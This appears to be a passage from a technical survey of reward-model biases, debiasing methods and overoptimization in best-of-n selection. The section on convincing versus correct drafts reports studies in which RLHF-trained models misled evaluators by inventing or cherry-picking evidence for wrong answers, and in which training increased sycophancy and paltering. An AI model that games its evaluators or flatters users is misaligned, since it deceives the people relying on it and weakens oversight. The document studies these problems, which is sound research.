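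Each model's answers vary in length, so the regression can compare how often a model wins with the longer answer and with the shorter one. But it doesn't measure each answer's quality separately. If a model's longer answers contain more useful content, β includes the value of that content, and the adjustment removes credit for it as well as for padding. Features the regression leaves out, such as a confident tone, still count toward a model's strength.

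*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs at three levels of quality for 30 tasks. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs that people judged, so no regression could reliably separate the effects of length and quality. People chose the better output in only 66.9% of pairs, so they were not just picking the longer one. Twelve annotators also rejudged pairs with the lengths reversed, but the paper cautions that rewriting an output to reach a word count may also change its quality.

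Removing the effect of length entirely makes a reward model less accurate at predicting people's preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes 2025 experiments that weakened the link between reward and length in two ways. Both lowered overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

Reward models can depend on style more than voters do. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Arena votes to build a test in which style and preference conflict. Four of five reward models picked the answer voters preferred in fewer than 37% of pairs.

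### Convincing drafts and correct drafts

A model trained on people's approval could learn to write convincing drafts without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write drafts that a reward model scores highly. They used programming problems and reading questions with two possible answers. For the reading questions, the reward model was trained on Arena votes in one version and on judgments of similar answers in another. For the programming problems, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests.

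The researchers then had people judge 250 problems of each kind. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer and its supporting argument were right. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. After training, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers:

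| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

According to the evaluators' feedback, the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they supplied the full text, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.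 They tested only the version with the Arena-based reward and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

Cutting the stories was only part of the cause. When Chandna and colleagues used the shortened texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The criticism also applies less to the programming result, since only about a third of those prompts lost any text.

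Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many developers cut long inputs and that hiding the story imitates a reviewer with no time to read it. Some human review does work that way, but hiding the story makes the experiment weak evidence about well-built training. The study is still evidence about how well people select answers. Even before the disputed training, evaluators accepted 41 to 47% of the model's wrong answers to reading questions that it got wrong both before and after training.

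*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how training can increase a related problem, agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Roughly, this happens when agreeing drafts receive a higher average reward than other drafts, and biased human comparisons can create that gap.

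### Ranking many drafts by hand

Comparing every pair among n drafts takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 120 for sixteen drafts and 2,016 for sixty-four. At three minutes each, the pace in *HREF*, one person would need six hours for sixteen drafts and about 100 hours for sixty-four.

The number of pairs grew the same way in *PARIKSHA*, which compared models. Its 20 Hindi models made 190 pairs for each of 20 prompts, and repeats added to check consistency brought the total to 4,180 comparisons. Three people judged each one, which comes to more than 1,000 hours at five minutes per judgment. Watts and colleagues say this design would be unmanageable with hundreds of prompts.

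A knockout tournament would cut the time needed to compare sixteen drafts from six hours to 45 minutes, but one mistake can eliminate the best draft. If that draft wins each comparison 80% of the time, it wins all four rounds only 41% of the time. Having three independent annotators vote on each comparison raises its chance to 64%, but requires 45 judgments instead of 15.

Order seems to matter little when people compare two drafts carefully. Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of their comparisons with the answers swapped, and both people and GPT-4 gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. That result applies to pairs read close together, but someone who reads sixteen drafts in a row must also remember the early ones and may be tired by the last.

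A person can save time by first discarding the clearly bad drafts, which annotators agree on most, and then comparing the few that remain. Even this first step is partly subjective. When the annotators in *PairPref* marked every reply they found acceptable, they chose exactly the same set in 62.0% of cases.

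## What reward models reward

A reward model learns what people prefer only from the drafts in its training comparisons. In those drafts, easily detected features such as length or bullet points often correlate with quality, so a model can predict the labels well by rewarding these features instead of accuracy or usefulness. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A selector that relies on such a model can choose the wrong draft when these features don't correlate with quality among the drafts it scores.

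### How comparisons leave room for shortcuts

If the preferred draft is also the longer one in every training pair, a score that measures quality and a score that counts words fit the data equally well, and so does any mixture of the two. More pairs of the same kind cannot settle which score is right. *Reward Bias Substitution* makes the general point that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, however large the sample. Real collections include some pairs in which the shorter draft won, and these limit how far a model can rely on length. Where such pairs are rare, as in *JudgmentBench*, little in the data corrects that reliance.

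Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for this kind of imbalance in 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a public collection of comparisons used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair was laid out as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Neither imbalance is large, and some of it may be justified, since a list is often the clearest way to answer.

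### When a bias changes the pick

A reward model's bias can change which draft is picked only if the drafts differ in the feature it favors or penalizes. A preference for length hardly matters if all sixteen drafts run to about 300 words, but if they range from 100 to 900 words, even a small bonus per word can decide the winner.

A simple model shows how much this costs. Suppose that

score = quality + 0.5 × length + noise

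where quality and length are independent, normally distributed and have a standard deviation of 1 among the drafts for one prompt. The noise is normal too, with a variance of 0.25. The score then has a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22. Its correlation is 1/1.22 = 0.82 with quality and 0.5/1.22 = 0.41 with length. The highest of sixteen scores lies 1.77 standard deviations above average, so best-of-16 raises quality by 0.82 × 1.77 = 1.44 standard deviations and length by 0.41 × 1.77 = 0.72. If the drafts average 400 words with a standard deviation of 100, the picks average 472.

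Without the length term, the quality gain would be 1.58. The bias makes the picks noticeably longer but lowers their quality by only 0.14 standard deviations, so a selector with an obvious length bias can still be well worth using.

The loss in quality depends on how length and quality are correlated in the pool. Only that correlation varies in the table, and the scoring rule stays the same.

| Correlation of length and quality | Quality gain with the bias | Quality gain without it | Change in length with the bias |
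|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1.44 | 1.58 | +0.72 |
| +0.5 | 1.56 | 1.58 | +1.25 |

Length bias does the most harm in the first row, where longer drafts tend to be worse. An unbiased selector would have picked shorter drafts there, but the actual picks are exactly average in length, so comparing their length with the rest of the pool would not reveal the bias.

In the last row, the bias barely reduces the quality gain. A weight of 0.2 on length, instead of 0.5, would even raise the gain to 1.59, because length is a useful hint when the direct reading of quality is noisy. The shortcuts are hard to train away partly because some reliance on length can make a reward model more accurate on drafts like those it was trained on.

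### Padding, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models overvalue five features of answers: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and vagueness (making many broad claims with little detail). For each feature, they needed pairs of answers that differed in that feature and little else.

For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add more of it. Rewriting also changes other things, such as word choice, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites rather than using the original. Both texts were GPT-4o rewrites, so the model's incidental changes were less likely to favour one side. The researchers collected 100 pairs for each feature and three human judgments on each pair.

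The four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, often disagreed with the human majority. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They chose jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The models chose the vague version about 61% of the time. For both jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority in more than half of the pairs. If the models' choices on jargon had been unrelated to people's, they would have disagreed in about 49% of pairs, given how often each side chose it.

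A reward model's strong preference for a feature is not necessarily a fault, because people may share it. The reward models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and disagreement between them was lowest for this feature. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did.

Across the five features, a feature's presence correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models may have turned mild imbalances in the training data into much stronger preferences, although the experiment did not test this by varying the data.

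The length result does not necessarily contradict the general human preference for longer answers. GPT-4o was told to make each answer longer and change nothing else, which mostly produces padding, while a longer draft in an ordinary pool may contain more information. The annotators also often disagreed about length. Their agreement rate of 71.9% means that about five in six majority verdicts were decided by two votes to one. Verdicts on vagueness were more consistent, but the three annotators for vagueness were the paper's own authors, because the questions needed expert knowledge.

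All of these tests used pairs, and the researchers did not run best-of-n. Drafts in a real pool may differ much less in jargon or vagueness than pairs written to bring out the contrast.

### Length bias in both directions

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length, and some seem to have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tried each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the model pad the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

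| Reward model | Correct solution is short | Correct solution is padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The old DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. It scored 83.7% when the correct solution was padded because it favours longer solutions, and the padding made the correct one longer. The four newer models all did worse with this padding. A reader might also prefer the shorter of two correct solutions, but would not choose a wrong solution for being shorter.

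The direction of a length bias depends on where one measures it. On RewardBench 2, a general test set, the same four newer models' scores tended to rise with length, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.47, but those figures mix drafts for different prompts. Fein and colleagues drew 64 drafts for each maths problem and measured the correlation between score and length within each pool. It was almost zero for the four newer models, between −0.02 and +0.03, and +0.30 for DeBERTa. As the worked example showed, a correlation near zero does not rule out a bias, but it makes a large effect on which draft is picked less likely. The clear penalty for padded solutions may matter little when all the drafts are of ordinary length.

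### Confidence, agreement and familiar style

The five reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When only the correct answer had this phrase, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice maths questions, the four newer models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the blunt version less than 6% of the time. If one draft is cautious and correct and another is confidently wrong, a selector that uses one of these models may well pick the wrong one. Hosking and colleagues' human annotators also overlooked errors in assertive drafts.

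To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward model otherwise got right. The models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, did so 58% of the time.

All five reward models also showed a weaker tendency to give higher scores to text that was more predictable to the language model Qwen2.5-7B than to other language models, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. This could matter in pools that mix drafts from several models, because the selector might favour one model's style. But the correlations combine data from many prompts, and text that is predictable to a capable model may also be better text.

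### Subtracting the effect of length

The simplest fix is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each word or character. In the worked example, subtracting 0.5 × length restores the full quality gain of 1.58. Subtracting 1.0 × length makes the score favor short drafts as strongly as it originally favored long ones, and the quality gain is again 1.44. The right penalty also depends on the task, since extra words may be padding in one and necessary detail in another.

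Huang and colleagues proposed local regression for this purpose, which is more flexible. It estimates the typical score for drafts of each length and subtracts it from the scores of drafts of that length.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares both repairs with its own method on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs in which the better answer is more elaborately styled and pairs in which it is plainer. The table gives results for FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3.

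| Repair | Better answer is more styled | Better answer is plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Local regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron intervention | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Local regression reversed the bias but left overall accuracy unchanged. A developer who looked only at the plainer pairs would have seen a 30-point improvement.

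Repairs like this can also fail because they measure length bias across prompts, while best-of-n compares drafts for the same prompt. Suppose essay prompts get long drafts with high scores and factual prompts get short drafts with low scores. Across all the drafts, score rises with length, even if length makes no difference to the scores of drafts for any one prompt. Subtracting this overall trend would then penalize the longer drafts for every prompt, creating a new bias toward shorter ones.

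Fein and colleagues found something like this in tests on pools of 64 drafts. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Huang and colleagues' correction reduced the average size of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within single prompts, however, four of the five reward models favoured shorter drafts after the correction. In three of those four, this preference was stronger than the original length preference, which had been for longer drafts in two models and shorter drafts in one. On the maths problems, the correction gave all four newer models a new preference for longer drafts. The share of AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

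### Editing the reward model

A reward model turns each draft into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and computes the score from that list. Some repairs remove the part of the hidden state that represents an unwanted feature. Fein and colleagues average the hidden states of padded solutions, subtract the average for short ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. For any new draft with hidden state h, they compute

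h′ = h − (p · h) p

and score h′ instead of h. The term p · h measures how far the draft lies along the verbosity direction, so the subtraction makes all drafts equal in that respect. The method needs a few hundred example pairs and no retraining.

On the padded maths solutions, this raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 56.2% to 75.5% and barely changed its accuracy on short ones. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. The drop still counts as a successful repair, because it came from removing a length preference that had hidden DeBERTa's inability to judge the maths.

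The gains were much smaller in real selection. The table shows how often each reward model picked a correct solution from 64 drafts.

| Reward model | No repair | Verbosity direction removed | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
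| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% |

Removing the direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the improvement came from DeBERTa. The newer models' scores had almost no link to length in these pools, so there was little to correct. On AlpacaEval, where a model judge compared the old and new picks and adjusted for length, four of the five reward models chose slightly better drafts after the correction, while AllenAI-Llama-8B chose worse ones.

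This treatment worked poorly on sycophancy. A reward model represents agreeing with a user who is right much as it represents agreeing with one who is wrong, so removing one also removes the other. On one set of reasoning tasks, the edit lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's harmful agreement from 55.4% to 52.4% but cut its helpful agreement from 78.0% to 19.6%.

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons, the units whose activity makes up a model's internal state. They find the neurons whose activity most closely follows length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or word overlap with the prompt, and fix each one at its median value. The edit affects less than 2% of neurons. They report improvement without the usual trade-off between styled and plain answers, but the RM-Bench results for FsfairX barely changed. With a second reward model, accuracy on the plainer pairs rose by about two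 points.

Shinoda and colleagues had reward models pick the best and worst of five drafts for each of 60,000 prompts, then trained language models on those pairs. In a test with a Llama model, the neuron edit to the second reward model raised the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 47.5% to 50.1%, while a length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. When the evaluation adjusted for length, the penalty did better, with a win rate of 44.5% compared with 41.9% for the neuron edit.

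Liu and colleagues change only the reward model's final layer, which turns the hidden state into a score. Their method, BiasReducer, prepares a separate edit for each of several features. For a new set of drafts, it applies the edits for the features that most affect the scores there, which doesn't require knowing which drafts people prefer. On their test of Arena votes in which style and preference conflict, average accuracy rose from about 33% to 51%. They also tried one edited reward model in best-of-n. In Claude Sonnet 5's evaluation, the picks had less padding and flattery and were of comparable quality.

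### Changing the training

Developers can also deal with a shortcut while training the reward model. A 2024 design called ODIN gives the model two outputs, one for the effect of length and one for everything else, and uses only the second when scoring. Developers must train a new reward model to use this method and decide in advance which feature to separate.

Counterfactual data supply the comparisons that the original training data lacked. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither draft had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected draft, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other draft. They made between 500 and 1,000 new pairs per feature. On the test pairs, the model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its score on a general benchmark barely changed.

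The improvement varied by feature. Disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.7 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 36.0), and disagreement over jargon fell by 17.0. The models chose the longer draft 15.2 points less often, but disagreement over length fell by 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. Their overall rate of choosing the longer draft had moved closer to people's, but they were hardly better at choosing it when people did. Disagreement over lists and sycophancy may have risen slightly. The reward models had not overvalued those features, so there was no excess to correct.

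Combining several reward models is another common approach, but it does little against a bias that all of them learned from the same data.

### When a repair moves the bias elsewhere

A repair can remove one bias and strengthen another. Suppose that a score rewards both length and confidence:

score = quality + 0.5 × length + 0.5 × confidence + noise

The noise variance is again 0.25, and each of the three features has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that longer drafts tend to hedge more, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, while quality is independent of both. Best-of-16 then raises quality by 1.44 standard deviations and length and confidence by 0.36 each. Removing the length term leaves the quality gain at 1.44 and makes the picks 0.36 standard deviations shorter than average. But the confidence gain doubles to 0.72, because the two biases had been partly cancelling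 each other.

If length and confidence were unrelated in the pool, the same repair would have raised the quality gain from 1.33 to 1.44. The benefit of a repair therefore depends on the drafts as well as the reward model, so a test on a fixed set of pairs cannot determine it. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this for training. It constructs four cases with the same reward model, the same repair and the same results on a fixed test set, even when the test includes each draft's true quality. The cases differ only in the language model at the start of training. The repair works in two cases, though in one of them it strengthens a second bias. Quality falls in the other two, and in one of those there is also a shift to another bias.

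The paper's main experiment shows a harmful shift in practice. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO, a method in which the model writes several drafts for each prompt and learns to write more like those with above-average rewards. The rewards came from Skywork-Llama-8B, minus a penalty for each token. The researchers tested three penalty levels, including zero, with four training runs at each.

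The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens, with no penalty, to 170, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with open answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and sycophancy did not change measurably.

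Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers suggest that because hedging takes words and reward models score confident text highly, a model trained to be brief drops its hedges first. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment does not rule out a simpler one, that the model answers less accurately when it writes less. The experiment also used only one language model and one reward model.

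*Reward Bias Substitution* then surveys 30 published papers on repairing preference learning and finds that none reports enough to show that it removed a bias without another taking its place. Five show quality falling in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when the researchers retested the methods. One of those two is Fein and colleagues' paper on direction removal, which shares three authors with the survey. Twelve report better quality after training or selection but do not track enough other features, and the remaining thirteen do not measure quality at that stage. Readers therefore cannot tell from the papers whether the repairs worked. None of the 30 measured confidence after training or selection.

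None of these studies shows best-of-n selection shifting from favoring long drafts to favoring confident ones. The tests on pools of 64 drafts found that some corrections for length bias fail or do harm, but they did not measure the confidence or sycophancy of the chosen drafts. Such a shift may do less harm in best-of-n than in training, because training changes how the model writes and can push it further toward confident answers at every step, while best-of-n can only choose among drafts already written. The arithmetic above shows that the shift is still possible in selection whenever the pool contains drafts that are both short and overconfident.

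The effects of repairing a reward model are much easier to check in selection, because nothing has to be retrained. One can score the same stored pools of drafts with the old and the repaired reward model, then compare their picks for correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends repeating such tests with at least two language models, because a repair that works on one model's drafts may fail on another's.

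## When more drafts make the pick worse

In the normal model, the expected quality of the pick keeps rising as the pool grows, but more and more slowly. With real reward models, it can peak and then fall. Researchers call this overoptimization and often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues traced the whole rise and fall using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. In each pair of drafts, the one this gold model scored higher always counted as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The drafts came from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model trained on human examples to follow instructions. For each prompt, the proxy picked the draft it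 scored highest out of n, and the gold model scored that pick.

As n grew, the picks' proxy scores kept climbing, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores and smaller declines afterwards. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Drafts from a larger writing model, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and improved less with selection, but their gold score peaked at almost the same strength of selection.

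The experiment doesn't account for the gold model's own errors in predicting what people want, which a proxy that copied it perfectly would also make. The proxies and the gold model also come from the same family, so they may share errors that human judges would count against a proxy.

The decline also occurs when the gold score is simply whether an answer is right. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had small language models solve the school maths problems of GSM8K. When the smallest of four reward models made the selection, the best of 8,192 drafts from one language model was correct less often than an ordinary draft. Selecting from the same number of drafts still helped with the other three reward models.

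### Measuring the strength of selection

To put different pool sizes on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far selection moves the output away from the model's ordinary drafts. Their measure, the KL divergence, is the average of log(q/p) over the chosen drafts. Here p is the probability that the model writes a given draft, and q is the probability that the whole procedure returns it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n,

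KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 0.64 nats for four drafts and 3.2 nats for sixty-four.

The formula follows from the drafts' ranks alone. Let u be the share of the model's drafts that score lower than a given draft. An ordinary draft is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, so its u has density 1. The best of n drafts has a u below t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ, so its u has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the ratio q/p, since the ordinary density is 1. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n for the best of n drafts, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation doesn't depend on the drafts' quality, so a useless reward model produces the same KL as an excellent one.

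The derivation assumes that the same draft practically never appears twice in a pool. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Always selecting the good one only doubles its probability, so the KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.2 nats for sixty-four drafts and grows without limit as the number of drafts increases.

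Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error for sixty-four drafts is below 0.01 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for a page of prose, which a model almost never writes the same way twice, but it can be far off for yes-or-no answers.

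### The shape of the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues use d for the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score over an ordinary draft then follows

gain = d × (α − β d)

where the constants α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers found this form by trial and error on pools of up to 1,000 drafts. They then ran a pool of 60,000 to test its predictions, and it held up. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and it is back to zero at twice that distance.

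The table shows the curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, which put the peak at d = 2.

| Drafts | KL in nats | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Sixteen drafts capture 90% of the largest possible gain. The gain is nearly flat between 64 and 1,000 drafts, so missing the best number of drafts by a factor of four or five loses very little. It would take about 24 million drafts to eliminate the gain entirely.

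The α term matches the normal model's prediction, because d grows roughly in proportion to E[max of n] for large pools. The β term describes the departure from that model. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors cannot cause a decline, because with such errors average quality always rises with the score. They attribute the decline mainly to drafts unlike those in the proxy's training data, where a shortcut such as rewarding length no longer works. In their experiments, β shrank smoothly as the proxies got larger, which they interpret as a steady improvement in robustness.

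KL can be used to compare results only within one method. When the researchers trained the writing model by reinforcement learning against the same proxies, both the rise and the fall took far more KL than with best-of-n.

### Why rare errors win

Even rare scoring errors can determine which draft is picked from a large pool. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 has an oddity that earns it the top score in any pool, and that its true quality is 2 standard deviations below average. Among the other drafts, scores and quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. Only 0.2% of ordinary pairs would include a draft with the oddity, so it would hardly affect the results of a pairwise accuracy test.

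| Drafts | Chance that the pool contains an odd draft | Expected gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.0 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.2 |
| 256 | 23% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.5 |

With 1,000 drafts, this selector does worse than random choice, although it is exactly the same selector that gained 1.2 standard deviations from sixty-four.

Best-of-n can make any particular draft at most n times as likely as it is in ordinary sampling. An error that affects a share ε of ordinary drafts can therefore affect at most a share nε of the picks. If a reward model misjudges 0.1% of ordinary drafts, this limits misjudged drafts to 0.8% of the picks from pools of eight, but for pools of 1,000 the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

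### Light and heavy tails

How much harm large pools do depends partly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger (the tail of the error distribution). In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error. They calculate the average quality of drafts that score above a threshold as the threshold rises without limit. Enlarging the pool in best-of-n has much the same effect as raising the threshold.

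Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A draft that scores 10 then has, on average, a quality of 5 and an error of 5, because two values of 5 are more likely than one value of 10 and one near 0. Now suppose one draft in 1,000 has an error above 10. A quality of 10 or more still occurs less than once in 10²² drafts, so a draft that scores 10 nearly always has ordinary quality and a huge error.

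Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of both cases. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted drafts grows without limit as selection gets stricter. If the error's tail is heavy (in a slightly stronger sense) and quality's tail is much lighter, the average quality falls back to that of a random draft. In training, a limit on KL does not help when rewards are heavy-tailed, because a model can then reach any average reward with arbitrarily little KL.

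The results for drafts above a threshold depend on the error being independent of quality, and the researchers say this seems not to be true of real reward models. If the error is independent, the pick is at worst an average draft. Picks fall below average, as in the table of odd drafts, only if the drafts with large positive errors are also worse than the rest.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of tail real scores have. The larger model's scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens did not clearly show either kind of tail. They also searched directly for token strings that the larger model overrated. The best string they found was so improbable that a chat model producing it just 1% of the time would diverge from its usual behaviour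 by 13 nats. The chat model's average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points.

So these reward models show no clear sign of heavy tails. The test is indirect, though, because it measured the scores, not their errors. A sample of 16,000 is also too small to show much about mistakes that occur once in 100,000 drafts.

### What the training data can support

A reward model's training data puts its own ceiling on the gain, which Aouad and colleagues derive in a simplified model where each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ:

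expected gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, M is the number of training comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit.

The K term applies because a procedure with a small KL stays close to random choice. The M term applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, give no information about any others. A selector can therefore do no better than the best suitable response among those 2M, and the largest of N normal draws grows like √(2 log N). The researchers also construct a procedure that comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when K and M are large.

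Real reward models learn something about drafts outside their training data, so the theoretical model might have failed badly in practice. To test it, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 drafts for each of 128 new prompts and found the pool size at which each proxy's picks had the highest average gold score.

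For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak gains and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to tell which is right. A curve in √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M explained 57.1%, which rules out growth that fast. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M fit very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

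Either way, extra comparisons raise the ceiling slowly. If p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. The formula also suggests keeping K near log(pM). For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the useful number of drafts grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer who knows that 50 drafts work well with one data set could try 500 after collecting ten times as much data. The formula is less help in finding the first 50, because nobody can measure p directly. It also gives only the height of the peak, not the decline beyond it. All the experiments used a reward model as the gold standard, so the formula still needs to be tested with human preferences.

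### Is taking the top score a good rule?

Two recent papers, both co-authored by Adam Block, agree that best-of-n does harm when n is too large, but disagree about whether another rule can beat it when n is exactly right. Both consider procedures that can only draw drafts from a model and score them with an imperfect reward model. They compare the result with that of an imaginary better writer, called the comparator, and call the difference regret.

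Huang and colleagues measure success by average true quality, and the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error on ordinary drafts, ε². The difficulty of the task depends on a coverage coefficient C, which is the ratio of the comparator's probability of writing a draft to the model's, averaged over the comparator's drafts. If the comparator writes only drafts from the model's best 1%, in their usual proportions, it is 100 times as likely as the model to write each of them, so C = 100.

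Under these assumptions, no procedure can guarantee a regret much below √(Cε²). The regret of best-of-n has one part that shrinks like C/n, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good draft, and another that grows like √(nε²), because a larger pool is also more likely to contain an overrated one. With the best choice of n, the guarantee is about (Cε²)^(1/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases where the regret is actually that large. If Cε² is 0.0001, for example, the best possible guarantee is around 0.01 and the guarantee for best-of-n is around 0.046, leaving out constants and logarithms.

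The gap closes if the largest ratio is close to the average. This happens when answers are either right or wrong and the comparator writes only right ones, in the same proportions as the model does. The largest ratio is far above the average if the comparator nearly always writes like the model but, one time in 1,000, produces a masterpiece that the model would write one time in a million. The average ratio is then about 2, and the largest is about 1,000.

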